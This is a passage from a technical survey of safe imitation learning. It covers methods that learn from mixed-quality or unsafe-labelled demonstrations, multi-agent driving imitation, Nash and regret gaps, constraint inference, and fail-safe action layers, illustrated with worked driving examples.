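A simpler approach leaves out the critic and changes how much each recording counts in cloning. In the version of discriminator-weighted cloning that Burnwal and colleagues tested, a classifier $d(s,a)$ estimates how likely a state-action pair is to be non-preferred, with a correction for the unsafe pairs hidden in the pool. Each pooled pair then gets a weight of $1-d(s,a)$.

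Suppose 90% of drivers speed on a certain road, and the classifier gives speeding a score of 0.9 and legal driving a score of 0.2. If each is weighted by one minus its score, speeding counts for $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ and legal driving for $0.1\times0.8=0.08$, so the policy still speeds 53% of the time. If every driver speeds there, no set of weights can produce a legal speed. OSIL's cost term can push the policy towards a speed that nobody drove, but the critic must then evaluate an action for which it has no data.

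The older method of Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, tries to subtract the unsafe drivers from the pool. It assumes that the pool is a mixture of exactly two kinds of behaviour, preferred and non-preferred. Let $d_U$, $d_P$ and $d_N$ be the occupancy measures of the pool, the preferred behaviour and the non-preferred behaviour, each scaled to sum to 1. If a share $q$ of the pool is non-preferred, then

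$$d_P=\frac{d_U-q\,d_N}{1-q}.$$

Nobody knows $q$, so Jang and colleagues use the smallest value of $d_U/d_N$ over all state-action pairs. This is the largest multiple of $d_N$ that can be subtracted from $d_U$ without making any frequency negative. SafeDICE then applies behaviour cloning to the pool, with weights that favour what remains after the subtraction. The designer has no penalty weight to tune, which is an advantage when testing a bad setting could cause an accident.

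For example, suppose a fifth of the drivers are unsafe and spend 10% of their time speeding and 10% tailgating, while the other drivers do neither. Speeding and tailgating each make up 2% of the pool, the smallest ratio is 0.2, and the subtraction removes both. If some otherwise careful drivers also tailgate, the pool might contain 2% speeding and 5% tailgating. The smallest ratio is still 0.2. The subtraction removes all the speeding but only reduces tailgating to 3.75%, because the method treats the remaining tailgating as preferred behaviour.

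In the OSIL tests, SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most tasks. Burnwal and colleagues suggest this may be because SafeDICE assumes two kinds of demonstrations, while their pool contained the whole range from safe to dangerous. That is probably not the full explanation, because in another of their studies, described below, the pool did consist of two distinct groups, and SafeDICE's average cost was noticeably lower than plain cloning's on only two of six tasks. The way $q$ is estimated may also contribute. It depends on the smallest ratio, so one badly estimated pair can make the subtraction far too small. In Jang and colleagues' own tests, on other simulated benchmarks, SafeDICE was safer than the competing methods.

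All these methods need the recorded actions as well as the marks. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) criticises SafeDICE for this requirement, which is a practical problem. For instance, a bystander's video of a crash does not record how the driver steered or braked. The paper's method learns from observations alone, but its training loop resembles GAIL's, so the policy has to act in the environment during training.

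### Labelling whole trips

A label on a whole trip does not show which moments were dangerous. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) treats this as a multiple-instance learning problem, in which labels apply to groups of examples (called bags) instead of single ones.

SafeMIL draws two bags of 128 clips, one from the non-preferred demonstrations and one from the pool. It adds up the learned costs in each clip, averages the totals over each bag, and trains the cost model to give the non-preferred bag the higher average. Suppose 10% of the non-preferred clips contain a violation, compared with 2% of the pool's clips. If we drew only one clip from each source, usually neither would contain a violation, so comparing them would provide little information. With 128 clips in each bag, the non-preferred bag has about 13 clips with violations on average and the pool's bag has about 3, so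 the non-preferred bag almost always has more.

SafeMIL then clones the pool, giving each demonstration $\tau$ the weight

$$w(\tau)=e^{-C(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $C(\tau)$ is the demonstration's learned cost and $\beta$ is 0.5. A cost of 0 gives a weight of 1, a cost of 0.5 gives 0.37, and a cost of 2 gives 0.02. This can bring back the problem with deleting risky trips. An emergency stop may look much like the moments before a crash, and if the model gives it a cost of 2, it practically disappears from the training data. OSIL avoids this by cloning every pooled action at full weight, but its cloning term then keeps pulling the policy towards the violations too.

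### Why average cost is not enough

Suppose one policy has a cost of 5 on every trip, and another has a cost of 0 on eight trips out of ten and 25 on the other two. Both average 5, so both meet a budget of 5, but the second policy's worst trips are much worse. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) captures this difference. At the 20% level, it is the average cost of the worst 20% of trips, which is 5 for the first policy and 25 for the second.

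Both of Burnwal and colleagues' studies measured CVaR, the average cost over the worst runs, although none of the methods they compared trains a policy to reduce it. The table shows the SafeMIL results. In each cell, the first number is the average cost and the second is the average cost over the worst 20% of runs. Both are relative to the average cost of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs, so a negative number means a lower cost than the reference. The preference-based method learns a score that ranks pooled demonstrations above non-preferred ones, then uses that score to weight behavior cloning.

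| Task | Plain cloning | Discriminator-weighted | Preference-based | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 15 / 61 | 19 / 67 | 9 / 34 | 7 / 29 | 1 / 7 |
| Swimmer | 90 / 222 | 118 / 269 | 60 / 181 | 143 / 321 | 10 / 56 |
| Ant | 39 / 128 | 45 / 127 | 26 / 99 | 41 / 120 | 1 / 5 |
| Circling | 83 / 227 | 85 / 228 | 5 / 28 | 65 / 195 | 39 / 107 |
| Goals | 10 / 49 | 15 / 59 | 11 / 54 | 11 / 51 | 6 / 41 |
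| Buttons | −11 / 85 | −15 / 70 | −15 / 65 | −11 / 95 | −10 / 97 |

SafeMIL was clearly the safest method on the three speed tasks. On the circling task, the preference-based method was much safer than SafeMIL. On the button task, every method had a lower average cost than the reference policy, but in the methods' worst 20% of runs, costs were 65 to 97 above the reference policy's average.

*SafeMIL* summarises these results as a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best alternative. The ratio ranges from about 30 on the ant task to 0.12 on the circling task, where SafeMIL did worse. The median is the midpoint between 1.9 on the goals task and 5.5 on the walker task. These ratios compare costs in excess of the reference policy's cost, not total costs. If the reference policy for the walker had a cost of 10, excesses of 1.2 and 6.9 would mean total costs of 11.2 and 16.9, a ratio of only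 1.5.

CVaR at 20% can still be low for a policy that very rarely causes disasters. If one run in 100 has a cost of 100 and the others have none, the average over the worst 20% is only 5. Both studies tested each policy on 50 runs, which would include no such disaster about 61% of the time.

Nobody has compared OSIL and SafeMIL directly, and their published scores are not comparable because the two studies used different pools and reference policies.

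### What if the drivers are not competent?

OSIL, SafeDICE and SafeMIL all copy the pool of demonstrations, so they can only work if most of it is worth copying. Burnwal and colleagues call the need for many high-reward demonstrations a key limitation of OSIL. If half the taxi drivers regularly got lost, the policy would learn to get lost too. The safety term would not correct this, because a car can avoid accidents without reaching its destination.

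Burnwal and colleagues built their pools from recordings above the 50% mark for reward to ensure that the demonstrations were competent, then deleted the reward labels so that the learner never saw them. They chose the non-preferred demonstrations by true cost in the same way. A taxi company would need another way to make both selections, such as customer ratings and accident reports.

The marked demonstrations can differ from the pool in more than safety. On the walker task in the OSIL tests, they earned an average reward of 4,007, compared with 2,810 for the pool. A cost model that penalised high speed would fit these labels well, and it would be correct because speeding is the only danger on that task. But on a motorway slip road, a policy that had learned to avoid all fast driving would be dangerous.

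*OSIL*'s appendices describe a harder test, in which the non-preferred set also included low-reward demonstrations and the pool included demonstrations of every kind. None of the methods learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks. A policy can perform a task badly in many ways, such as standing still or going round in circles, and examples of these displace examples of unsafe behavior in the non-preferred set. High-reward demonstrations still dominated the pool, so the test shows the effect of giving low-reward and unsafe demonstrations the same label, not the effect of a mostly incompetent pool.

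A designer who also has a set of safe demonstrations can use DexDICE, the method by Seo and colleagues described earlier. On a simulated benchmark, it stayed within the cost limit on 31 of 38 tasks.

Seo and colleagues also tested DexDICE on a real wheeled robot that had to drive around two obstacles to a goal. One person recorded 114 runs with a joystick. Ten were deliberately aggressive, ten deliberately cautious, and the rest served as unlabelled data. The trained robot reached the goal in all ten trials, in 16.9 seconds on average, and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned only from the cautious runs took 36.0 seconds, reached the goal in eight trials and spent 3.8% of the time too close.

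This is encouraging because the data came from a human. But ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and one person acted out both styles, so the test did not include two people who disagree.

### Hazards that nobody marked

OSIL warns that the agent may not learn to avoid a dangerous behaviour if the marked examples don't include it. The training loss can also make such a behaviour look safe. Suppose overtaking a stopped school bus makes up 1% of the pooled driving and never appears in the marked trips. Any clip that shows it must then come from the pool, so OSIL's loss lowers the cost of overtaking a bus. SafeDICE has a similar problem. With $q=0.2$, its subtraction raises the share of bus overtaking from 1% to 1.25%.

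A small set of unsafe demonstrations is likely to miss some hazards. If a hazard occurs on 5% of unsafe trips, a random sample of five trips will miss it 77% of the time, and a sample of 50 will miss it 8% of the time. Real examples are also not chosen at random, since cameras catch speeding and red-light running much more often than tailgating. A designer should therefore list the known hazards and make sure that the set marked unsafe contains several examples of each.

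### When people disagree about what is unsafe

In another test on the circling task, up to half of the marked demonstrations were random samples from the pool. OSIL's performance fell as the share of wrong labels rose, but with 20% wrong it still did better than the alternatives. Random errors like these mostly weaken the contrast between the marked set and the pool, whereas reviewers who consistently apply different standards change which behaviour the cost model learns to avoid.

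Suppose drivers follow another vehicle at 3 metres in 300 of the 1,000 trips and run a red light in another 50. Two reviewers each check a random half of the trips. Both mark red-light running, but only the strict reviewer marks the 3-metre gaps. Together they mark 50 trips for red lights and 150 for gaps. Close following then appears in 75% of the marked trips but only 30% of the pool, so the cost model learns to penalise it, even though only one of the two reviewers objects to it.

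The strict reviewer prevails because these methods do not treat an unmarked trip as evidence of safety. Marking bad examples therefore pushes the rule towards the strictest reviewer, whereas methods that infer limits from safe experts tend to end up with the most permissive expert's rule, as the previous section described. If both reviewers checked every trip, the company would at least see that they disagree about the 300 trips, and could decide on a following distance before training.

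Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that examples chosen by people can carry human biases, and suggest that regulators may need to oversee their collection. They could not measure this effect in their experiments because they selected the non-preferred demonstrations by true cost, without human reviewers.

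## What changes when several learned agents act together?

So far, a learned policy has mostly driven one car among people or recorded traffic. When learned policies drive all the cars, each car's mistakes change the situation the others must handle. Training the cars together helps, but not much if one car later departs from the group's usual behaviour, because the recordings may not cover the situations that follow. The group can respond badly in those situations even if it copies safe experts perfectly in every recorded one.

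### One policy for a hundred cars

Simulators for testing self-driving cars need many realistic drivers. A policy trained to drive one car among replayed recordings of traffic often fails when copies of it control the other cars too. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) explains why. A small error by one car puts nearby cars in situations that never came up in training, and eventually many cars fail at once.

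Their remedy, PS-GAIL (GAIL with parameter sharing), has the copies drive together during training. A single network controls many cars at once, choosing each car's actions from that car's own view of the traffic. GAIL's critic scores every car's driving, and the pooled experience is used to update the network. The method assumes that all drivers have the same goals and the same available actions, and that the value of an action to one driver doesn't depend on what the others are doing at the same time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues concede that real traffic violates all three assumptions. For example, a driver may want to change lanes only if nobody else is doing so.

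Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, added a safety penalty to PS-GAIL and called the result Reward Augmented Imitation Learning (RAIL). Its objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[D(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[D(s,a)]+r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{1}_U(s,a)],$$

where $s$ and $a$ contain the states and actions of all the cars. The critic $D$ learns to give high scores to the human drivers' state-action pairs and low scores to the policy's, so the first two terms measure how easily it can tell them apart. The set $U$ contains the forbidden pairs, $\mathbf{1}_U$ is 1 for a pair in that set and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is a fixed penalty weight.

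In the experiments, the penalty depended on what the car did. The binary version charges it only when a car crosses a threshold, and the smooth version starts charging a little earlier:

| Behaviour | Binary penalty | Smooth penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | $R$ | $R$ |
| Leaving the road | $R$ from 0.1 m past the edge | Rises from 0 to $R$ within 0.5 m of the edge |
| Hard braking | $R/2$ from 3 m/s² | Rises from 0 to $R/2$ between 2 and 3 m/s² |

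If several penalties apply at once, only the largest counts. Braking hard during a collision therefore adds no penalty, but braking hard just before one still adds up to $R/2$ per time step. This can discourage a car from braking in time. Suppose one time step of hard braking would certainly prevent a collision that also counts for one step. Because the braking penalty is half the collision penalty, braking lowers the expected penalty only if a collision is more likely than not without it. The critic may still reward earlier braking if the human drivers braked earlier.

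The recordings covered 45 minutes of traffic on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. The first 15 minutes served as training data and the rest as test data. In each test, the policy controlled 100 cars in a recorded scene for 20 seconds. With either kind of penalty, the cars stayed closer to the real drivers' speeds and positions than they did under PS-GAIL. They also collided, left the road and braked hard less often.

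Penalising collisions was likely to reduce them. It is more interesting that lane changes, time gaps between cars and the spread of speeds also became more like those of the human traffic, even though no penalty covered them. RAIL had one advantage in the comparison, a search over values of $R$ from 0 to 5,000. The best values were 2,000 for the binary penalty and 1,000 for the smooth one.

The study had many human experts and an explicit penalty for unsafe driving, a rare combination. But it pooled the drivers and did not measure how much they disagreed.

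### What sharing a policy does to the drivers

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also analyzed RAIL in an ideal case, where the networks can represent any function and the critic is optimal in every round. Training then converges to the occupancy measure with the smallest squared distance to the drivers' own, among those in which all cars use the same policy and forbidden pairs never occur.

When all the simulated cars share one policy, it averages the drivers it learned from. Suppose one driver follows the car in front closely 90% of the time, and another does so 10% of the time. Under the shared policy, every car follows closely 50% of the time. In theory, this averages how often the drivers follow closely and not the distances they keep, so no car has to drive at a compromise distance. But the simulator no longer contains a driver who tailgates almost constantly, and a self-driving car needs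 to be tested against that driver. In practice, the network outputs a single bell curve over actions, so it can also average the actions, with the problems described earlier.

The safety condition removes the forbidden behaviour and redistributes its share among the permitted ones. Suppose drivers cruise 70% of the time, brake gently 25% and brake hard 5%. If hard braking is forbidden, the closest permitted mix is 72.5% cruising and 27.5% gentle braking, ignoring the limits imposed by the cars' dynamics. Half of the hard braking becomes cruising, even though the drivers were slowing down at 3 m/s² or more whenever they braked hard.

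If the drivers never do anything forbidden, the condition removes none of their driving. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider this the normal case and give staying on the road as their example. But forbidding hard braking also removes some real driving, because in the tests in their 2020 article, the recorded drivers braked hard more often than a GAIL policy trained on the recordings.

The RAIL paper acknowledges that its method does not capture different types of driving behaviour. A related method, Burn-InfoGAIL, gives the policy an extra input that represents a driving style, and rewards it for driving in a way that reveals that style. An earlier method of this kind drew the style at random at the start of each simulation, so a cautious driver could turn aggressive when the policy took over the car. Burn-InfoGAIL instead infers the style from the recorded driving just before the takeover,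 so the simulated driver keeps the same style.

### A situation that good driving prevents

In all these tests, every simulated car keeps following the learned policy. Now suppose that one of them doesn't.

Two cars approach a merge, with car A slightly ahead. Car B can stay behind or pull alongside. If B pulls alongside, A can hold its speed, which forces B to drop back, or give way. The table shows how many seconds each car gains:

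| B's choice | A's choice | B gains | A gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | (none needed) | 0 | 0 |
| Pull alongside | Hold speed | −1 | +1 |
| Pull alongside | Give way | +3 | −3 |

The expert in car A would hold its speed. The expert in car B knows this and always stays behind. Their policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither expert can gain by changing only their own policy.

The recordings therefore contain only merges in which B stays behind. A pair of learned policies can copy these exactly, with the same occupancy measure and results as the experts. But the recordings contain no examples of what A should do when B is alongside. Theoretical work on cloning commonly has the policy pick every action with equal probability in a state that has no data. Car A then gives way half the time, and B gains $\tfrac12\times3-\tfrac12\times1=1$ second on average by pulling alongside.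 A million more recordings would not change this, because the expert in car B never pulls alongside when A would hold its speed.

Tang, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, use two measures to separate the success of the copy from its weakness. They consider a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to every agent. Write $J_i(\sigma)$ for agent $i$'s expected total reward if everyone follows the recommendations $\sigma$, and $J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)$ for its reward if agent $i$ alone deviates according to a rule $\phi_i$. With $\sigma_E$ for the expert's recommendations, the value gap is

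$$\max_i\big[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big],$$

the most that any agent loses because the group follows the copy instead of the expert. The regret of a set of recommendations is

$$\mathcal{R}(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)\big],$$

the most that any agent could gain by deviating. The regret gap is $\mathcal{R}(\sigma)-\mathcal{R}(\sigma_E)$. When each agent has its own independent policy and there is no mediator, researchers usually call the regret the Nash gap.

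In the merge, the value gap is 0. The experts' regret is also 0, and the copy's is 1, so the regret gap and the Nash gap are both 1. Tang and colleagues split an agent's gain from deviating into three parts, which for car B are

$$\underbrace{J(\sigma,\phi)-J(\sigma_E,\phi)}_{1-(-1)=2}+\underbrace{J(\sigma_E,\phi)-J(\sigma_E)}_{-1-0=-1}+\underbrace{J(\sigma_E)-J(\sigma)}_{0-0=0}=1 .$$

The last part is the ordinary difference in value, which imitation training can reduce. The middle part is what an agent would have earned by deviating against the experts, and no learner can change it. The first part compares the copy with the experts after an agent deviates, so reducing it requires knowing what the experts would have done in situations they avoided.

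Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can grow in proportion to the length of the task even if the copy matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. In the example, a car that meets 100 such merges could gain 100 seconds. Conversely, a copy that has the same regret as the expert under every possible reward function and deviation also has the same value.

Most practical work on imitating groups has nevertheless aimed to reduce the value gap, according to Tang and colleagues. Their examples include PS-GAIL and work on the newer driving simulators Nocturne (2022) and Waymax (2024). That goal is reasonable if every car in the simulator will follow its learned policy. But the simulator is built to test how traffic reacts to a self-driving car that behaves in a new way, and a small value gap is little evidence of how the simulated traffic will react.

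### Asking experts about situations they avoid

One solution is to use data in which the experts visit every state. Tang and colleagues show that if each state makes up at least a share $\beta$ of the visits, the regret gap of cloning is at most a multiple of $\varepsilon uH/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average imitation error, $H$ is the number of steps, and $u$, as in the analysis of DAgger, is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the experts then take over. If the rarest state makes up one visit in 10,000, the factor $1/\beta$ makes the bound 10,000 times larger.

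Their method MALICE removes the factor $1/\beta$ by giving more weight to recorded states that a deviation would make common. It still needs every state to appear in the data. A second method, BLADES, extends DAgger to groups. It lets an agent deviate, records the states that follow and asks the experts what they would do there. In the merge, it would ask driver A what to do with B alongside.

Both methods go through every possible deviation in each round. A deviation specifies a response to each recommendation in each state, so with ten states and two actions, each agent has $2^{20}$ possible deviations, or about a million.

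*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) avoids this enumeration. It studies two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as in the merge. It defines the Nash gap as the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. For cloning, its bound on the gap is proportional to $\mathcal{C}/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The coefficient $\mathcal{C}$ measures how much more often a player who exploits the learned policies would visit a state than the experts did.

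Suppose the expert in car B pulled alongside by mistake in 1% of merges, while an exploiting driver would do it every time. The ratio is 100, so the bound requires $100^2=10{,}000$ times as many demonstrations as it would if the ratio were 1. If the experts never pull alongside, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Using the recordings more cleverly cannot fix this in general. Freihaut and colleagues construct a game in which every method that learns from fixed recordings has a Nash gap of at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. This holds even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions change the state.

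*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows what that result left open, that recordings would not be enough even if they covered every state that a rational opponent of the experts might visit. The proof uses a game with three states, and the merge is a simplified version of it. In the merge, pulling alongside loses a second against the expert, so a rational driver would never try it and the recordings already cover everything a rational driver would do. Pulling alongside benefits a driver only against the copy. Recordings must therefore also cover the states that a player might visit to exploit a policy unlike the experts'.

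The alternative is to keep the experts available for questions. The three methods below do this, and $\varepsilon$ now stands for the Nash gap that the designer is willing to accept:

| Method | What it needs besides the experts' answers | Growth in questions | Increase if $\varepsilon$ is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | A program that finds the best way to exploit any policy | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 times |
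| MURMAIL | Practice in the environment | $1/\varepsilon^8$ | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | Practice in the environment | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |

MAIL-BRO repeatedly uses a program to find the best response to each player's current policy, plays that response, and queries the expert for an action in a state that comes up. MURMAIL has no such program, so it trains an opponent to steer the game towards states where the learner and the expert differ most. This works because an opponent can gain little against a policy that stays close to the expert's wherever the opponent can lead it. But training the opponent also requires expert answers, so MURMAIL needs many more queries.

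MAIL-WARM, from the follow-up paper, separates exploration from imitation. It first learns to reach each state at each time step while the other player follows the expert's policy, then uses what it has learned to collect the experts' actions in those states. No method can improve on the $1/\varepsilon^2$ growth.

The bound is still far more answers than human experts could give. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is $H^7S^3A^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. For a toy game with ten steps, ten states and two actions, this comes to about 8 trillion answers for a gap of 0.1. Worst-case bounds usually overstate what a typical problem needs, but these methods currently show what is possible in principle and are not yet a practical way to train, for example, a fleet of cars.

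The simulation results match the theory. In small games where the recordings missed exploitable states, cloning failed while MURMAIL reduced the Nash gap. Where coverage was good, cloning could reach the same gap with less data. In the follow-up, MAIL-WARM did better than the earlier query methods in games where cloning failed. None of these tests included human experts, disagreement between experts or a safety constraint.

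### When copying is enough

*Matching Multiple Experts* looks for conditions under which fixed recordings are enough. The Nash gap is zero if the experts play a Nash equilibrium and visit every state, and the copy matches their state-action frequencies exactly. The gap can be close to its maximum if the experts leave some states unvisited, or if the copy matches their state frequencies but not their actions.

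The paper illustrates the second failure with a cooperative game in which two players earn rewards by coordinating their actions. Players who fail to coordinate can visit the same three states equally often but earn −1 per step instead of an average of $2/3$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference in total discounted reward is about 167. The same problem could affect methods that learn from video and match only where cars go, because two groups of cars can produce the same traffic pattern with different actions.

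Exact matching is impossible with finite data, so a designer would like to convert a measured imitation error into a Nash gap. One version of this task is to find the smallest Nash gap that any policy with a given imitation error could have in a given game. *Matching Multiple Experts* proves that this is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for that. It remains hard when the designer knows all the rewards, and even in games with two players and a single move.

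The hardness result covers only the best case over all policies with a given error, not a particular policy. In a small, fully known game, a designer can still compute the Nash gap of a given set of policies by solving for each agent's best response while holding the others' policies fixed. The result also does not rule out upper bounds, which matter more for a guarantee.

The paper gives such a bound for experts with dominant strategies, meaning that each expert's policy is best for that agent whatever the others do. With $n$ agents and a cloning error of $\varepsilon$, the Nash gap is then at most

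$$\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With two agents, a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.001, the bound is 40, while the largest possible gap is 200. With 100 agents the bound is 2,000, which exceeds the largest possible gap and so guarantees nothing. Full coverage is unnecessary when no deviation can beat the expert's own policy. The merge does not meet this condition, because car B's best choice depends on whether car A would give way.

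Between these cases, the bound has an extra term, $\delta(\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\delta$ measures how far an agent's best response can move when the other agents' policies change by $\varepsilon$. $\delta$ is zero with dominant strategies and can be as large as 2. It can be at its maximum for every non-zero error, even if perfect copying would recover the equilibrium. The paper suggests that rewarding agents for some randomness makes their best responses change more gradually, and it examines this effect numerically.

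### Inferring limits from interactions

Interaction also makes it harder to learn a safety rule from behaviour. When two robots pass each other, each one's path depends on the other's, so a method that treats the other robot as a moving obstacle can misinterpret both paths. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) infers the safety rules from all the agents' paths together.

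The method assumes that each demonstration is a local Nash equilibrium, so no agent could reduce its own cost by slightly changing its path within the limits. This gives a set of equations for every agent. If an agent could lower its cost by moving in some direction, a limit must be stopping it, and that limit has a positive Lagrange multiplier. A limit that is not stopping any agent has a multiplier of zero. The method searches for all the limits that satisfy these equations for every agent at once.

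Suppose two robots are each meant to take the straightest path they can, but they bend their paths to pass 1.5 metres apart. They could have taken straighter paths by passing closer, so the minimum distance must be 1.5 metres. If they instead pass 4 metres apart on straight paths, any minimum up to 4 metres fits the data. The method counts a plan as guaranteed safe only if it satisfies every minimum that fits the data, which in this case means keeping the robots at least 4 metres apart. A plan is guaranteed unsafe only if it violates every such minimum, and all other plans stay undecided.

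Some limits can never be recovered from demonstrations. For example, if a wide barrier always keeps the robots 4 metres apart, the demonstrations can't show whether they would otherwise stay 1 metre or 2 metres apart.

In simulation, the method recovered minimum distances, maximum distances and a rule that one robot must keep another in sight. For a simple minimum distance, the search took 0.03 seconds with two agents and 6.24 seconds with 100. In a test with three simulated quadcopters, the earlier single-agent method treated two as moving obstacles. It failed to find the third quadcopter's limit and wrongly classified the demonstrations as suboptimal.

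Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on wheeled robots, whose paths did not satisfy the equations exactly. In one test, the inferred limit was less accurate, but the plans were still safe because they kept to limits that fit all the data. In one of the simulations, plans based on a single best guess of the limit were unsafe.

In the tests, all the experts were programs that solved the same kind of game, mostly with known costs. Each agent could have its own limit, which would suit people with different standards. But people who keep extra distance out of courtesy would break the assumption that only a limit stops them from passing closer.

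### A small Nash gap is not safety

The Nash gap measures whether an agent could gain by changing its behaviour. It does not measure whether anyone gets hurt.

Suppose each of two drivers saves 3 minutes by speeding, whatever the other does, but delays the other by an average of 5 minutes through the added risk of a crash. Both drivers speed, and each ends up 2 minutes worse off than if neither did. The Nash gap is zero because a driver who slowed down alone would lose another 3 minutes. Speeding is a dominant strategy here, so the guarantee from *Matching Multiple Experts* applies in full and ensures that the learned agents faithfully copy both drivers' speeding.

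A large Nash gap can also be harmless. If every car waits ten seconds longer than necessary at an empty junction, any one of them could save ten seconds by leaving earlier, without endangering anyone.

The two do coincide if the game is about safety itself. Let $C(\mu,\nu)$ be the expected total safety cost when the learned car follows policy $\mu$ and another road user follows $\nu$. Suppose the car tries to minimise this cost and the other road user tries to maximise it. If $C^*$ is the cost at equilibrium and the learned pair has a Nash gap of $g$, summed over both players, then

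$$\max_{\nu}C(\hat\mu,\nu)\;\le\;C^*+g ,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the learned car's policy. Whatever the other road user does, the expected cost stays within a budget $d$ as long as $C^*+g\le d$. But the demonstrations would have to show a driver coping with someone who is trying to cause a crash, and ordinary traffic recordings don't.

A weaker link exists if every agent's reward includes a large enough penalty for its own violations. Suppose a trip with a violation counts as at least $W$ minutes in an agent's reward, and the agent could always avoid violations by itself with a trip that counts as at most $T$ minutes. With a per-agent Nash gap of $g$, its probability of a violation is at most $(T+g)/W$, because otherwise switching to the safe behaviour would save the agent more than $g$ minutes. With $T=3$ and $g=1$, the limit is 0.4% for $W=1{,}000$ and 40% for $W=10$.

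This only covers trips on which everyone follows the learned policies. It also assumes that each agent can stay safe through its own actions, but a driver can be hit from behind. In the games that Zhang and colleagues study, each agent chooses only among paths that respect the limits, so every equilibrium is safe by definition, but a real driver can ignore the limits.

Accidents also often start with a deviation that benefits nobody. A driver who falls asleep at the merge and drifts alongside car A gains nothing, so the Nash gap does not measure what happens next. Car A still has to respond, and its training data contain no examples of this situation, just as they contained none for the driver who did it on purpose. Guarding against such a neighbour requires a check that runs while the car is driving, such as the fail-safe layers covered in the next section.

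## How safe is the policy in situations no expert demonstrated?

A policy can meet a safety constraint in every training state and still break it on the road, because driving takes it to states that training did not cover. Suppose a car acts safely in every state its experts recorded, but has a 0.1% chance per step of drifting out of those states. At ten decisions a second, it drifts out on about 45% of one-minute trips, and training does not limit what it does next. Compounding error makes some drift likely, and other road users can also push the car into an unfamiliar state, as the sleeping driver at the merge does.

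A safety layer that runs while the car drives gives the strongest protection in situations no expert demonstrated, provided that other road users stay within the limits the designer assumed. Handing control to a person helps if the policy can detect that a situation is unfamiliar and the person can respond in time. Test runs can bound how often the policy breaks a safety limit, but only under the conditions of the test.

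### Checking each action against the worst case

In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) build a safety layer into the policy. A network outputs an action, here a forward and a sideways acceleration. Their method, FAGIL, computes which actions are safe in the current state and, if the network's action is not one of them, moves it into the safe set.

An action is safe if it leaves the car with at least one plan that avoids a collision whatever the other drivers do. If clearance is the distance to the nearest vehicle or road edge, the action must satisfy

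$$F(s,a)=\min_{\text{own plans}}\;\max_{\text{others' actions}}\;\max_{\text{later times}}\;(-\text{clearance})\;\le\;0 .$$

In the driving experiment, the car's plans were an emergency stop and some evasive manoeuvres, and the other drivers could go anywhere their maximum speed and acceleration allowed. Considering only a few plans can make a safe action look unsafe, but it can't make an unsafe action look safe.

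There are infinitely many possible accelerations, so FAGIL divides them into boxes and accepts or rejects each box as a whole. One version checks the centre of each box and uses a limit on how fast $F$ can change. If $F$ is −1.2 at the centre and can rise by at most 1 between there and the edge, the whole box is safe. The other version checks only the corners, which is enough if $F$ is convex. The experiment only roughly met the conditions for the corner version, so only the centre version gives a strict guarantee. Both versions need much more computation as the number of controls grows. With ten intervals per control, a car with two controls has 100 boxes, and a robot arm with seven joints has ten million.

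The layer leaves a proposal unchanged if it lies in a safe box. Otherwise, it shifts the proposal to the matching position in the nearest safe box. Suppose accelerations between −2 and 0 are safe and those between 0 and 2 are not. A proposal of 0.5 then becomes −1.5. Choosing the nearest safe action instead would turn every unsafe proposal into 0, the safety limit. FAGIL spreads them out because its training requires a probability density for every safe action. The density at −1.5 is the sum of the network's densities at −1.5 and 0.5. The drawback is a jump at the boundary, where a proposal of −0.01 stays the same but one of 0.01 becomes −1.99.

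The car also stores one complete escape manoeuvre, which it carries out if it cannot find a fully safe box at the next step. If it has a safe action at the start, it therefore stays safe for the whole planned period, as long as the assumptions about its own dynamics and the other drivers hold.

### Why training should include the layer

A designer could train the policy without the layer and add it afterwards. This takes less computation and is just as safe, but it can make the policy a much worse imitator. Geiger and Straehle give an example in which the expert always follows the car in front at a constant distance. The imitator occasionally gets too close, but during training it has learned to drop back. A layer added later prevents the car from getting too close, and the only action it leaves is to pull onto the side strip. No expert drove there, so the policy has not learned how to leave,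 and the car stays on the strip for the rest of the trip.

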